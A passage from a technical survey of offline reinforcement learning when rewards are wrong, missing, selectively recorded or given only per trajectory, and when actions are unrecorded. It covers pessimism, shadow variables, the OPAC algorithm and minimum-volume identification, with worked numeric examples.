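| Touches lava at step 4 | 16 | −16 | about −14 | −15 |
| Wanders until the episode ends | 10 | −10 | about −5 | −10 |
| Reaches the key and stays | 0 | 0 | about 10 | −1 |

The path to the key has the highest value in every column, even when the reward for touching the key is −1. This holds only if pessimism is strong enough. If the penalty for each step without data were only 0.05, the lava path would have a value of $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ under the negated rewards, and the agent would walk into the lava.

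In Li and colleagues' grid, PEVI reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards, while behaviour cloning failed. Cloning copies actions regardless of whether the data end soon after them.

### Pessimism as a constraint

Jiang and Xie describe pessimism as an incentive to stay within the current data distribution. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct and express it as a constrained problem. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the data, $\tilde r$ the possibly wrong reward, and $c_\mu(s,a)$ a cost of 1 for any pair that never occurs in the data and 0 for all others. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

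$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_{c_\mu} \le 0$$

where both values are averages over the starting states. The agent maximises the recorded reward, but only among policies that never leave the data.

The log does not determine the rewards of unrecorded pairs. A pessimistic algorithm has to find a policy that does well under every reward function that agrees with the log. One such function is $\tilde r - \lambda c_\mu$ with a large $\lambda$, which heavily penalizes leaving the data, so a policy can do well under it only if it rarely leaves. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC and several other algorithms behave this way. Their proofs do not cover CQL, the algorithm behind UDS.

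The CQL experiments are inconclusive. On the medium walker data, CQL scored 2.0 with zero rewards and 81.4 with the true rewards. But it scored only 2.1 with the true rewards after Li and colleagues deleted the falls, so the deletion alone could explain the failure.

### Positive data bias

Staying within the data is useful only if the policies that do so are good ones. Let $r$ be the true reward, $\pi^*$ the best policy under it, and $\Pi(\tilde r,\delta)$ the set of policies that solve the constrained problem to within $\delta$. Li and colleagues call the data $\frac{1}{\epsilon}$-positively biased for a class of rewards $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ if, for every $\delta \ge 0$,

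$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi(\tilde r,\delta)}\; V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\pi} \;\le\; \epsilon + O(\delta)$$

An agent that maximises any reward in the class loses at most about $\epsilon$ of true return, as long as it stays within the data. The bias is infinite when $\epsilon = 0$.

The theorem assumes that the data cover the best policy, that the rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that the algorithm is sufficiently pessimistic. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies, with high probability,

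$$V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \epsilon + O(\iota)$$

where $\iota$ can be made small with more data and stronger pessimism. A technical condition rules out problems in which leaving the data very slightly would earn a lot of extra recorded reward. The same $\iota$ bounds the discounted probability that the agent ever leaves the data. More data do not reduce $\epsilon$, which depends on how someone collected them.

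Data from an optimal policy are infinitely biased for every reward, because following that policy is the only way to stay within the data. Rewards that differ from the true one only by potential shaping are also harmless, since they rank all policies correctly. Wrong rewards can also work when the data have a length bias, meaning that longer recordings come from better behaviour. For example, the hopper and walker episodes end when the robot falls, so an agent that stays within the data has to stay upright. Even poor policies can produce this bias. An expert who occasionally takes a terrible action can destroy it, because that action is then part of the data.

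### When wider coverage hurts

Better coverage can make wrong rewards more harmful, as the earlier log of 998 records of L and 2 of R illustrates. If we negate the rewards, L averages −0.9 and R, whose two records both reached $x$, averages −1. After subtracting the penalties, the scores are about −0.95 and −2.05, so the learner still takes L. Now suppose there are five records of R and only one reached $x$. R averages −0.2, its penalty falls to 0.66 and its score is −0.86, so the learner takes R. The extra records would have been useful evidence against R with true rewards, but with negated rewards they let the learner act on a wrong preference, which the small number of R records had previously prevented.

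The robot data follow the same pattern. With true rewards, ATAC scored 84.8 on the medium hopper data and 101.5 on the more varied medium-replay data. With negated rewards, its score fell from 91.5 to 48.1. The medium-replay data contain more ways to stay upright, and the reward determines which of them the policy learns. Cheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so they have no length bias. On the medium-expert cheetah data, policies trained with the wrong rewards all did worse than cloning.

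UDS can have a similar problem. On a door-opening task with a varied set of 152,000 labelled steps, UDS never succeeded, while training on the labelled data alone gave a success rate of 14.8%. Reweighting raised the success rate to 30%.

### What the log identified

Setting every reward to zero adds no information about the true reward, so it is still not identifiable from the dataset. The good policies in these experiments depend on the additional assumption that staying within the data leads to good behaviour, which nobody can check from the states and actions alone.

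Someone who decides when to stop recording may supply this information without intending to. This happened in Li and colleagues' second set of experiments, on 15 robot-arm tasks with 110 trajectories per dataset. They modified the environment so that an episode ended with a terminal flag on success, while failed attempts ran out of time after 500 steps. The learner treats a flagged success as lasting forever, like the key in the grid. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards, 88% with zeros and 92% with negated rewards, compared with 58% for cloning. The terminal flag is close to a reward. Without it, all episodes would have had the same length, and Li and colleagues say that such data are generally not positively biased.

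The effect could reverse if an operator stopped recording at each success without adding a flag, because successes would then be the short recordings and a pessimistic learner would tend to avoid them. Li and colleagues warn that when the bias in the data conflicts with what the user intends, even the correct reward may not lead to the right behaviour. An agent can inherit a social bias from its data in the same way, and relabelling the rewards does not easily remove it.

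The effect can also be useful when the data is biased on purpose. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from 16 robot safety datasets and then ran ATAC unchanged. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine of them, while the best specialised safe-learning method for each dataset did so on seven. ATAC failed badly on tasks that involved circling, and each result is based on only three runs.

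### Later tests and benchmark scores

Two later studies found similar behaviour in applications. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) flipped the sign of some reward labels when testing insulin dosing learned from patients' preferences.

 

Performance fell substantially only when all the labels were wrong. Errors averaging out could not explain this, because a plain average would have the wrong sign once more than half the labels were negated. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* suggests that pessimism may have contributed, along with training data from a demonstrator whose aims resembled the patients', but does not test either separately.

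*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) compared UDS with more informative labels for a car that must brake for pedestrians. UDS was good enough in simple scenes, but scenes with hidden pedestrians needed better rewards. The effect of the labels varied between offline algorithms, and one algorithm learned to drive aggressively.

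These findings make it hard to interpret the benchmark score of a method that fills in rewards. A high score on the hopper may reflect accurate rewards, or it may reflect pessimism and the rule that episodes end with a fall. Li and colleagues propose training the same algorithm with zero, random and negated rewards as a control. They summarise the result as

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}}$$

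where $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return. Taking 100 as the best score, ATAC gives about 12 for the medium hopper data and 1.7 for the medium-expert cheetah data. A reward-filling method has much more opportunity to prove itself on the second dataset. The control needs true returns, so it suits simulators better than hospitals.

The PDS results show why such a control matters. On the walker, when both the labelled and the reward-free data were medium, setting the missing rewards to zero scored nearly as well as PDS. With random labelled data and expert reward-free data, zeros failed almost completely and PDS did well, so the predicted rewards clearly contributed in that case.

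Researchers can also compare the inferred rewards directly with the true ones. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which infers rewards from people's preferences, reports the correlation between the inferred rewards and the simulator's rewards, as well as the returns of the trained policies. The correlation measures how well the method recovered the reward. Returns alone don't measure this, because a policy can earn a high return even if the method recovered nothing.

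## Rewards recorded selectively or only as a total

PDS and the other reward-prediction methods assume that labelled steps are typical of unlabelled steps with the same state and action. This assumption fails when the size of a reward affects whether anyone records it. If patients with worsening symptoms skip their questionnaires, the completed ones make a treatment look better than it is. Selective recording can also make results look worse than they are. Wei and colleagues point out that an online shop can easily record that a customer bought nothing, but may miss a large purchase if the customer clicks an advertisement on a phone and then pays on a computer.

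### How much selective recording hides

In an example with a single state and action, half of patients feel well after a treatment (reward 1) and half feel unwell (reward 0). Patients who feel unwell return the questionnaire with probability 0.9, and those who feel well do so with probability 0.3. Out of 1,000 patients, on average 450 report a 0, 150 report a 1 and 400 report nothing. The recorded rewards average 150/600 = 0.25, although the true mean is 0.5. Predicting the missing rewards from the same 600 questionnaires leads to the same bias, and replacing them with zeros gives a mean of 150/1,000 = 0.15.

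Without any assumption about who failed to reply, the mean reward could be as low as 0.15, if all 400 missing rewards are 0, or as high as 0.55, if they are all 1. The mean is partially identified, and this interval is the tightest one possible from the log. More patients would not narrow it, because its width is the missing share, 0.4, times the range of possible rewards.

Such an interval is sometimes enough to choose between treatments. Another treatment with a known mean of 0.6 is certainly better. One with a known mean of 0.4 could be better or worse, and a learner that trusted the recorded averages would prefer it without justification. The uncertainty also adds up over time, so if the same situation arises at each of ten steps, the total reward could be anything from 1.5 to 5.5.

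### The next state as a shadow variable

Wei and colleagues get past these bounds by using the next state, which the log records for every patient, as a shadow variable. A shadow variable is a fully recorded variable that is related to the missing value but does not itself affect whether that value goes missing.

Suppose the next state is a blood test, which comes back good for 80% of patients who feel well and 30% of those who feel unwell. The same percentages hold among patients who returned the questionnaire, because only how patients feel affects whether they reply. Of the 150 patients who reported a 1, 120 had a good test, and of the 450 who reported a 0, 135 did. Among the 400 who reported nothing, 295 had a good test, or 73.75%. A group has that percentage only if 87.5% of its members feel well, since $0.875 \times 0.8 + 0.125 \times 0.3 = 0.7375$. So 350 of the missing rewards were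 1, and the overall mean is $(150 + 350)/1000 = 0.5$.

A bridge function packages this calculation. It assigns a number $b(s,a,s')$ to each next state so that, after any given reward, the numbers average to that reward:

$$E\big[b(s,a,S') \mid R = r, s, a\big] = r$$

In the example this gives two equations, $0.8\,b(\text{good}) + 0.2\,b(\text{bad}) = 1$ and $0.3\,b(\text{good}) + 0.7\,b(\text{bad}) = 0$. The solution is $b(\text{good}) = 1.4$ and $b(\text{bad}) = -0.6$. Neither value is a possible reward, but their average over all patients, 55% of whom have a good test, is the mean reward, $0.55 \times 1.4 - 0.45 \times 0.6 = 0.5$. Wei and colleagues keep the recorded rewards and use bridge values only for the missing ones, which gives the same mean.

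Adding the blood test to an ordinary reward regression would not remove the bias. Among patients with a good test, 73% felt well, but only 47% of those who replied did. Filling in the missing rewards from this regression therefore raises the estimated mean only from 0.25 to 0.30. Selective replies distort the share of patients with a good test who feel well, but not the share of patients who feel well who have a good test, and the bridge function uses only the second share.

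### Four conditions

The method needs four conditions, each of which has to hold at every step:

- Exclusion: among cases with the same state, action and reward, the next state is unrelated to whether the log contains the reward.
- Relevance: among recorded cases with the same state and action, the next state is related to the reward.
- Positivity: every possible reward has some chance of being recorded and some chance of being missing.
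- Completeness: the next state varies with the reward in enough different ways for a bridge function to exist and be unique.

Exclusion is doubtful whenever the next state can affect recording. Suppose the clinic sees the blood tests first and sends reminders to patients with bad results. Among patients who feel well, 50% of those with a bad test and 25% of those with a good test now reply, which is still 30% overall. Patients who feel unwell reply as before. Among the recorded patients who feel well, only 67% have a good test, and the bridge calculation gives a mean of 0.68. That is above the worst-case limit of 0.55, so an analyst could tell that something was wrong. But if the reply rates were 22% for a bad test and 32% for a good one, the result would be 0.45, which is also wrong but lies inside the interval. A hidden condition that affects both the blood test and the patient's willingness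 to reply would cause the same problem. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this kind of hidden influence as a limitation and leave methods for measuring its effect to future work.

Relevance can hold but be too weak to help. If 55% of patients who feel well and 50% of those who feel unwell later had good tests, the bridge values would be 10 and −10. Overestimating the overall share of good tests by one percentage point would then move the estimated mean from 0.5 to 0.7, whereas in the original example it would move only to 0.52.

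Positivity fails if some reward values are never recorded. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of users who rate only the films they enjoy, so that comedy and horror both appear to earn five stars. A shadow variable cannot correct this, because the log does not show what follows a low rating. Positivity also requires that every reward value is sometimes missing, but this matters less because the bridge function comes from recorded rewards only.

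Completeness is easiest to check when there are few states and rewards. A bridge function exists if the table of next-state probabilities has as many independent columns as there are possible rewards, so two next states are generally not enough for three rewards. Suppose patients could also report 0.5, and 40% of those who did had a good test. The values 1.4 and −0.6 would then average to 0.2 for them instead of 0.5, and no other pair of values would fit all three rewards. Uniqueness matters less for the mean reward, because every function that satisfies the bridge equation has the same average.

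### From one step to a policy's value

With continuous states and rewards, $b$ can't be found by solving a short list of equations. Wei and colleagues instead choose $b$ so that its errors, $b - R$, are as uncorrelated as possible with every function of the reward, state and action in a large class, because fitting $b$ to the recorded rewards by least squares would reproduce the distorted regression. They then fill in the missing rewards and run fitted Q-evaluation backwards from the last step. The target policy may depend on whether the previous reward was missing. For example, a doctor may lower the dose when a result has not arrived. The method therefore includes whether the previous reward was missing as part of the state.

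Their error bound grows with the square of the number of steps and is larger when the next state is only weakly related to the reward. It holds only if the target policy's action probabilities get ever closer to the behaviour policy's as a run goes on. For long runs, it is therefore informative only about policies that end up acting much like the behaviour policy.

In simulations with two-dimensional states and two actions, the bridge method had the smallest mean squared error at every sample size from 64 to 2,048 trajectories, with about 20%, 40% or 80% of rewards missing. Ignoring the missing rewards left an error that did not shrink with more data. Reward prediction did worst over long runs, because errors at one step feed into the fits for earlier steps. With 32 steps and only 20% of rewards missing, its mean squared error exceeded $10^8$. The gap was much smaller when the reward was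 a linear function of the states and action. In that case, with 80% of rewards missing, reward prediction did about as well as the bridge method.

The hospital test used records of 13,943 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays, over ten four-hour periods. The reward was the drop in an organ-failure score. No rewards were missing, so Wei and colleagues deleted some, choosing low rewards more often. The table shows estimates of the total reward under the target policy. The reference values, which use all the rewards, differ between rows because the target policy lowers doses after a missing reward.

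| Rewards missing | Reference | Bridge function | Inverse weighting | Missing rewards ignored | Reward prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 4.54 | 6.22 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.58 | 5.81 | 9.55 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.10 | 7.33 | 13.17 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.91 | 11.76 | 20.02 |

The bridge function was the most accurate throughout. At 80% missingness, however, its estimate was more than twice the reference, although Wei and colleagues describe it as close to the reference even under severe missingness. The standard error was only 0.03 and did not reflect this bias. The test was also unusually favourable because the recorded state includes the organ-failure score, so an analyst could have recovered every deleted reward exactly by subtracting one score from the next. Patients' answers to a questionnaire about how they feel would be much harder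 to reconstruct from later lab results.

### When the whole trajectory breaks off

The next state cannot serve as a shadow variable if it goes missing together with the reward, as when a patient leaves the hospital early. Wang and colleagues study this case using inverse weighting, which weights each recorded step by one over its probability of being recorded. In the questionnaire example, each reported 1 gets a weight of $1/0.3$ and each reported 0 a weight of $1/0.9$. The weighted counts are both 500, so the mean is again 0.5.

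Nobody knows the probabilities 0.3 and 0.9. To estimate them, Wang and colleagues need a shadow variable from before the patient left. They choose the weights so that the weighted steps match the full set of patients on quantities logged for everyone, including the shadow variable. For sepsis patients, they use the previous reading on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. This reading must not affect discharge given the current state, treatment, next state and reward. A doctor who waited for two good readings in a row before discharging a patient would violate that condition.

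Wang and colleagues prove that when dropout depends only on what the log already contains, unweighted estimates from the remaining steps are consistent, meaning they approach the true value as data accumulate. When dropout depends on the unrecorded reward or next state, these estimates can be biased. In a simulation with 1,000 trajectories of ten steps, the unweighted estimate had an average error of −0.03 in the first case and −0.61 in the second. Weighting reduced the size of the second error to about 0.02 or less. Without weighting, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 500 trajectories but only 82% with 1,000, because more data made the intervals narrower around the wrong value.

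About 72% of the sepsis trajectories were incomplete, but weighting changed the estimates very little. It raised the estimate for the highest-ranked policy from 5.00 to 5.12, with a standard error of 0.6. Wang and colleagues then took 4,490 complete trajectories and cut some of them short. This lowered the unweighted estimates of four policies by 0.57 to 0.72, and weighting brought all four back to within 0.1 of the estimates from the complete data. The policies ranked the same in all three sets of estimates, so the bias would not have changed which one an analyst chose.

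Wei and colleagues tested an adapted version of inverse weighting, which did poorly in their comparison. This version uses the bridge value instead of the reward to estimate the chance that the reward is recorded. In the questionnaire example, that amounts to weighting patients by their blood tests, which gives a mean of 0.30 even with unlimited data. Their results therefore do not show how Wang and colleagues' weights would have performed.

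### One outcome for a whole trajectory

Some logs have a score for each trajectory but none for its individual steps. A hospital may record only whether the patient recovered, and a teacher may mark a long proof only as accepted or rejected. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study what a learner can do with such data. In their main setting, each of $H$ steps has an expected reward between 0 and 1. The log contains one label $Y$ per trajectory, between 0 and $H$, whose mean is the sum of the expected rewards along that trajectory.

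Totals do not identify the rewards of individual steps. Suppose a run has two steps, each with a choice of L or R that does not affect the state. The average totals are 1.2 for LL, 1.6 for LR, 0.5 for RL and 0.9 for RR. Rewards of 0.9 for L and 0.2 for R at the first step, and 0.3 for L and 0.7 for R at the second, produce these totals. Adding 0.1 to both rewards at the first step and subtracting 0.1 from both at the second does not change the total of any policy, so the data fit both sets of rewards equally well and LR remains the best policy.

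The learner also does not need to see every plan. In this example, the total for LR must equal LL plus RR minus RL, or $1.2 + 0.9 - 0.5 = 1.6$. With 20 such steps, the totals for 21 suitably chosen plans determine the totals for all of the roughly one million plans.

The same reasoning works when actions do change the state, provided the behaviour policy depends only on the current state. Every recorded way of reaching a state can then be combined with every recorded way of continuing from it. If a candidate reward function gives the right total for all of these runs, its accumulated error before the state must cancel its error afterwards in every combination. The error before the state therefore depends only on the state reached, like the potentials in inverse reinforcement learning. The errors therefore cancel along any path made of recorded steps, including paths that no recorded agent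 followed from start to finish.

This argument can fail if the behaviour policy has memory. If the recorded agent in the two-step example always repeats its first action, the log contains only LL and RR. Each action still appears half the time at each step, so coverage looks perfect, but the total for LR is no longer identifiable.

Ren and Xie use a version of this result that allows for errors. Let $g$ be the error of a learned reward function at each step. For any policy $\pi$ and behaviour policy $\mu$,

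$$\Big(E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2 \;\le\; H\,C^\pi\; E_\mu\Big[\Big(\sum_{h=1}^H g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The left side is the squared error in the policy's value, and the expectation on the right is the average squared error in the recorded totals. Reward functions that fit the totals well therefore give accurate values for every covered policy, even if their per-step rewards are wrong. For 20 coin-flip choices, $H C^\pi$ is at most 40, whereas importance sampling over whole trajectories uses weights of up to about a million.

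### The OPAC algorithm

Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic), starts from a policy that acts at random and repeats two steps. First, it chooses a reward function $r$ and a Q-function $f$ to minimise

$$\sum_{h=1}^H E_D\big[f_h(s_h,\pi) - f_h(s_h,a_h)\big] + \beta\,B(f,r,\pi) + \beta\,E_D\Big[\Big(Y - \sum_{h=1}^H r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big]$$

where $E_D$ is the average over the log and $f_h(s_h,\pi)$ is the average of $f_h$ over the policy's actions. The first term is the policy's estimated advantage over the recorded actions, and minimising it is what makes the method pessimistic. The term $B$ measures how far $f$ is from the reward $r$ plus the value of what follows. The last term makes the rewards add up to the recorded outcomes.

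In the second step, OPAC multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(f/\eta)$ and rescales, so actions with higher estimated values become more likely. After $K$ rounds it has $K$ policies. The final policy picks one of these at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end.

Suppose the class of reward functions contains the true one, and the class of Q-functions satisfies Bellman completeness for every candidate reward function. Ren and Xie prove that with $n$ trajectories and enough rounds, the loss compared with the best policy is at most of order $H^2\sqrt{C^*/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Coming within $\epsilon$ of the best policy therefore takes on the order of $H^4 C^*/\epsilon^2$ trajectories, and the data need to cover only the best policy well.

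### What a total costs in data

Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can do better in general, using a chain of $H$ steps with two actions each, where actions never affect the next state. At each step, one action has a slightly higher reward than the other. The behaviour policy picks each action with equal probability, so $C^*$ is 2. The label is either 0 or $H$, with probabilities that make it correct on average. Any algorithm needs on the order of $H^4/\epsilon^2$ trajectories in the worst case.

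Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of $H^3/\epsilon^2$ for logs with a reward at every step, and they attribute the extra factor of $H$ entirely to compressing $H$ rewards into one label. A rough calculation for the chain shows that the noise in the label also matters. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the learner can estimate the difference between two actions at one step to within about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Mistakes of that size at all $H$ steps reduce the total reward by about $H\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so coming within $\epsilon$ takes about $H^2\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$ trajectories.

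| What the log of the chain contains | Noise variance, up to a constant | Trajectories needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reward of 0 or 1 at each step | $1$ | $H^2/\epsilon^2$ |
| The sum of those rewards | $H$ | $H^3/\epsilon^2$ |
| A single label of 0 or $H$ | $H^2$ | $H^4/\epsilon^2$ |

On a log scale, adding up the rewards thus accounts for half of the gap between the first and last rows, and using a label much noisier than a sum accounts for the other half. The cited bound of $H^3/\epsilon^2$ for per-step rewards must come from harder problems than this chain. With 100 steps and an allowed loss of 10, the three rows come to about 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 trajectories, ignoring constants.

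### Preferences between trajectories

Sometimes the log has no scores, only a person's judgement of which of two trajectories was better. Ren and Xie assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring the first trajectory is $1/(1+e^{-\gamma\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the first trajectory's total minus the second's and $\gamma$ sets how reliable the judge is. The only change to OPAC is to fit the rewards by logistic regression on the preferences instead of least squares on the totals. Preferences also leave a constant added to every total unidentified, but this does not affect which policy is best.

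The bound keeps the factor $H^2\sqrt{C^*/n}$ and multiplies it by a constant that depends on the preference model. Ren and Xie treat that model as fixed, but the constant also depends on the horizon. For a fixed $\gamma$, which measures the judge's reliability, it grows roughly like $e^{\gamma H/2}$. With $\gamma = 1$ and 20 steps, this makes the bound about 30,000 times larger. The constant grows this fast because a judge who rarely errs reveals little about the size of a difference, which also explains Skalse and colleagues' result on comparisons. If the judge's reliability falls with the horizon, so that $\gamma = 1/H$, the constant is about $3.2H$. The bound assumes the largest possible difference between two trajectories, so it may be too pessimistic when most pairs are close.

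### When every step has to succeed

All of these results depend on the outcome being a sum. Ren and Xie study the case where a run succeeds only if every step does, as with a proof that a single wrong line invalidates. They use the same chain, but now one action at each step is correct and the other ruins the run. With 20 steps, an agent that chooses by coin flip succeeds about once in a million runs, so almost every record shows the same failure. They prove that any learner can still have an expected loss of at least 1/8 with 262,144 trajectories, even though the best policy always succeeds. In general, the number of trajectories needed grows like $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps.

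The concentrability coefficient is still 2, and unlimited data would identify the correct actions, so the obstacle is sample size. With 20 steps, each failed trajectory rules out only one of about a million plans, whereas when the rewards were summed, the totals of 21 plans determined all the others. If the log recorded which steps succeeded, a single trajectory would reveal the correct action at every step, and if it recorded only how many succeeded, a few dozen trajectories would be enough.

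For outcomes that combine step rewards in other ways, Ren and Xie give a polynomial bound that depends on two coefficients. The first, $\kappa$, compares differences in step rewards with the differences they cause in the outcome, so it is large when very different rewards produce nearly the same outcomes. In the all-success problem with 20 steps, $\kappa$ is more than 10 million. The second measures how much of a difference in step rewards remains as the algorithm works backwards through the run.

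A large $\kappa$ does not always mean that good policies are hard to learn. For ordinary sums, $\kappa$ can be infinite because moving reward from one step to another leaves the total unchanged, yet Ren and Xie's bound for sums does not involve $\kappa$. They also give an example in which the outcome is the largest reward in the run and the last step always gives the maximum of 1. Every recorded outcome is then 1, so the log contains no information about the earlier rewards and $\kappa$ is again infinite. But every policy that stays within the recorded states and actions also earns 1, so these policies are all equally good.

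## What cannot be identified when no actions are recorded

Every method so far uses the recorded actions, even when the log contains no rewards. Without the actions, the two-action log shows only that $x$ follows $s$ 55% of the time. That fits the original effects of 0.9 and 0.2, but it also fits a coin flip between actions that lead to $x$ with probabilities 1.0 and 0.1, or two actions that both lead to $x$ 55% of the time. In the last case, the agent's choice makes no difference. Schur gives the example of a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. The television may be faulty, or someone out of view may be using a remote control, and a longer video would not show which.

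If we know that reaching $x$ earns 1, we can still use the log to bound the best policy's value between 0.55 and 1. The behaviour policy earns 0.55, which is an average over the two actions, so the better action earns at least that much. However, a learner cannot guarantee more than 0.55, because the effects of L and R might be swapped, and a policy that favours either action earns less than 0.55 in one of the two worlds.

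### What several demonstrators add

Schur addresses this by using recordings of several demonstrators and noting who appears in each. If the channel changes often for one viewer and rarely for another, the viewers must be causing some of the changes. This inference needs an exclusion restriction, meaning that the demonstrator's identity affects the next state only through the chosen action. The restriction fails if one viewer owns an older television that changes channels by itself more often.

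Under the exclusion restriction, what follows state $s$ for demonstrator $e$ is a mixture of the actions' effects, weighted by that demonstrator's policy $\pi_e$:

$$p(s' \mid s, e) = \sum_a P(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi_e(a \mid s)$$

For a fixed state, we can write these equations for all demonstrators as one matrix product, $P = T\Pi$. Each column of $P$ holds one demonstrator's next-state frequencies, each column of $T$ one action's effects, and each column of $\Pi$ one demonstrator's policy. Suppose one demonstrator takes L 80% of the time and another takes it 30% of the time. Then

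$$\begin{pmatrix}0.76 & 0.41\\ 0.24 & 0.59\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.2\\ 0.1 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.3\\ 0.2 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

The log gives the matrix on the left, and the learner must recover the two on the right. For any invertible matrix $S$, $TS$ and $S^{-1}\Pi$ have the same product as $T$ and $\Pi$, so many factorisations fit unless other constraints rule them out. One such constraint is that every entry must be a probability.

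In this example, each demonstrator's frequency of reaching $x$ is a weighted average of the two actions' probabilities, so it lies between them. The better action must therefore lead to $x$ with probability at least 0.76, and the worse one with probability at most 0.41. Every pair of values in these ranges fits the log. For instance, the probabilities could be 1 and 0 if the demonstrators took the better action 76% and 41% of the time.

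Having two demonstrators is still better than having one. We now know that the choice changes the probability of reaching $x$ by at least 0.35 and that the best policy earns at least 0.76. More recordings of the same two people would not narrow the ranges. Neither would a third demonstrator who reached $x$ 60% of the time, but one who reached it 85% of the time would raise the lower limit on what the best policy earns to 0.85.

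### The minimum-volume theorem

Schur selects the factorisation with the smallest $\det(T^\top T)$ among those that fit. This determinant is the squared volume spanned by the columns of $T$. With two actions and two outcomes, it equals the squared difference between the actions' probabilities of reaching $x$. The rule therefore attributes to the actions the smallest influence that can explain the differences between demonstrators.

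Schur proves that this recovers the true effects and policies, apart from the order of the actions, under three conditions. The number of actions must be known. No action's effects may be a weighted combination of the other actions' effects, so there must be at least as many possible next states as actions. The demonstrators' policies must be "sufficiently scattered".

In the example, the rule returns 0.76 and 0.41, the closest pair that fits, implying that each demonstrator only ever takes one action. The true values are 0.9 and 0.2. Since the rule is wrong even though the first two conditions hold, the policies cannot be sufficiently scattered, although 80% and 30% look quite different.

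The definition shows why. Treat each policy as a vector of $k$ action probabilities. Non-negative combinations of these vectors must cover the whole cone

$$C_k = \Big\{v : \sum_a v_a \ge \sqrt{k-1}\,\|v\|\Big\}$$

and a further requirement excludes borderline cases. For $k=2$, squaring both sides leaves $v_1v_2 \ge 0$, so $C_2$ is the entire positive quadrant, including the vector $(1,0)$. Adding up policies can produce $(1,0)$ only if none of the policies used puts any probability on R. Some demonstrator must therefore always take L and, by the same argument, another must always take R.

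With more actions, $C_k$ contains the vector that gives zero to one action and equal weight to all the others, so for every action there must be demonstrators who never take it in that state. With three actions, no demonstrator has to be fully predictable. Six are enough if each uses only two of the actions, in the ratio 75 to 25, and every ordered pair of actions occurs once. An entropy-regularised expert, like the one in inverse reinforcement learning, takes every action with positive probability, so no number of such experts satisfies the condition. How often these experts make inferior choices gives some information about their rewards if the log includes actions, but if it doesn't, those choices make it harder to identify what the actions do.

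The proof compares volumes. An alternative factorisation replaces $T$ with $TS$, which multiplies the volume by $|\det S|$. The alternative policies $S^{-1}\Pi$ cannot have negative entries. When the true policies are sufficiently scattered, this constraint implies that $|\det S|$ is at least 1, with equality only if $S$ reorders the actions. In the example, the rule selects $S = \Pi$, whose determinant is $0.8 \times 0.7 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, so the difference between the actions shrinks from 0.7 to 0.35.

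No other rule could have avoided this error without extra information, because the log would be the same if the actions led to $x$ with probabilities 0.76 and 0.41 and each demonstrator stuck to one action. With two actions, the rule's answer is still a useful lower bound. The better action's value can't be below 0.76, so a pessimistic learner would assign it that value. The answer also improves as the demonstrators become more consistent. Someone who takes L 95% of the time reaches $x$ 86.5% of the time, only 3.5 percentage points below the true value.

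Schur also describes how to train neural networks on this principle, adding a penalty when the learned policies become too similar, but reports no experiments.

### Outcomes that only one action produces

Economists meet the same mixture problem when, for example, a survey misrecords who received a treatment. Jochmans, Henry and Salanié (2021), in *Inference on Two-Component Mixtures under Tail Restrictions*, study mixtures of two distributions whose proportions vary with some observed variable while the distributions do not. This is the exclusion restriction again, and earlier work had shown that it gives only partial identification. Jochmans et al. identify everything by also assuming that very high outcomes come almost entirely from one distribution and very low outcomes almost entirely from the other.

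The same idea works for demonstrators who mix their actions. Suppose a light flashes after 5% of L actions and never after R, and a bell rings after 5% of R actions and never after L. The demonstrators who take L 80% and 30% of the time then see the light in 4% and 1.5% of their runs, so the first takes L $8/3$ times as often as the second. They hear the bell in 1% and 3.5% of runs, so the first takes R $2/7$ times as often. Only L rates of 80% and 30% satisfy both ratios. With the policies known, the frequencies 0.76 and 0.41 give two equations in two unknowns, whose solution is 0.9 for L and 0.2 for R.

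The light alone would identify the effect of R. Subtracting $8/3$ times the second demonstrator's frequencies from the first's cancels L's contribution, and dividing by $1-\tfrac{8}{3}$ gives $(0.76 - \tfrac{8}{3}\times 0.41)/(1-\tfrac{8}{3}) = 0.2$. The effect of L would remain only partially identified.

When no outcome is exclusive to one action and the two outcome distributions separate only at the extremes, the estimates depend on rare events and so require a larger sample. Jochmans and colleagues show that these estimates converge more slowly than usual. A third demonstrator provides a check, because every pair of demonstrators should give the same effects.

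### Which action is which

Even when we can fully identify the effects of the actions, we cannot tell which action has which effect. We may learn from the log that one action leads to $x$ 90% of the time, but not whether that action is L or R. We also solve for the effects separately in each state, so "action 1" might mean L in one state and R in another.

Schur proves that the order of the actions is the same in every state if the states form a connected continuum, the effects vary continuously across it, and no two actions ever have the same effect. A few labelled actions are then enough to name the actions in every state. If the states fall into disconnected regions, each region needs its own labels. When there are finitely many states, each state is its own region, so a few labels are not enough unless something else links the states.

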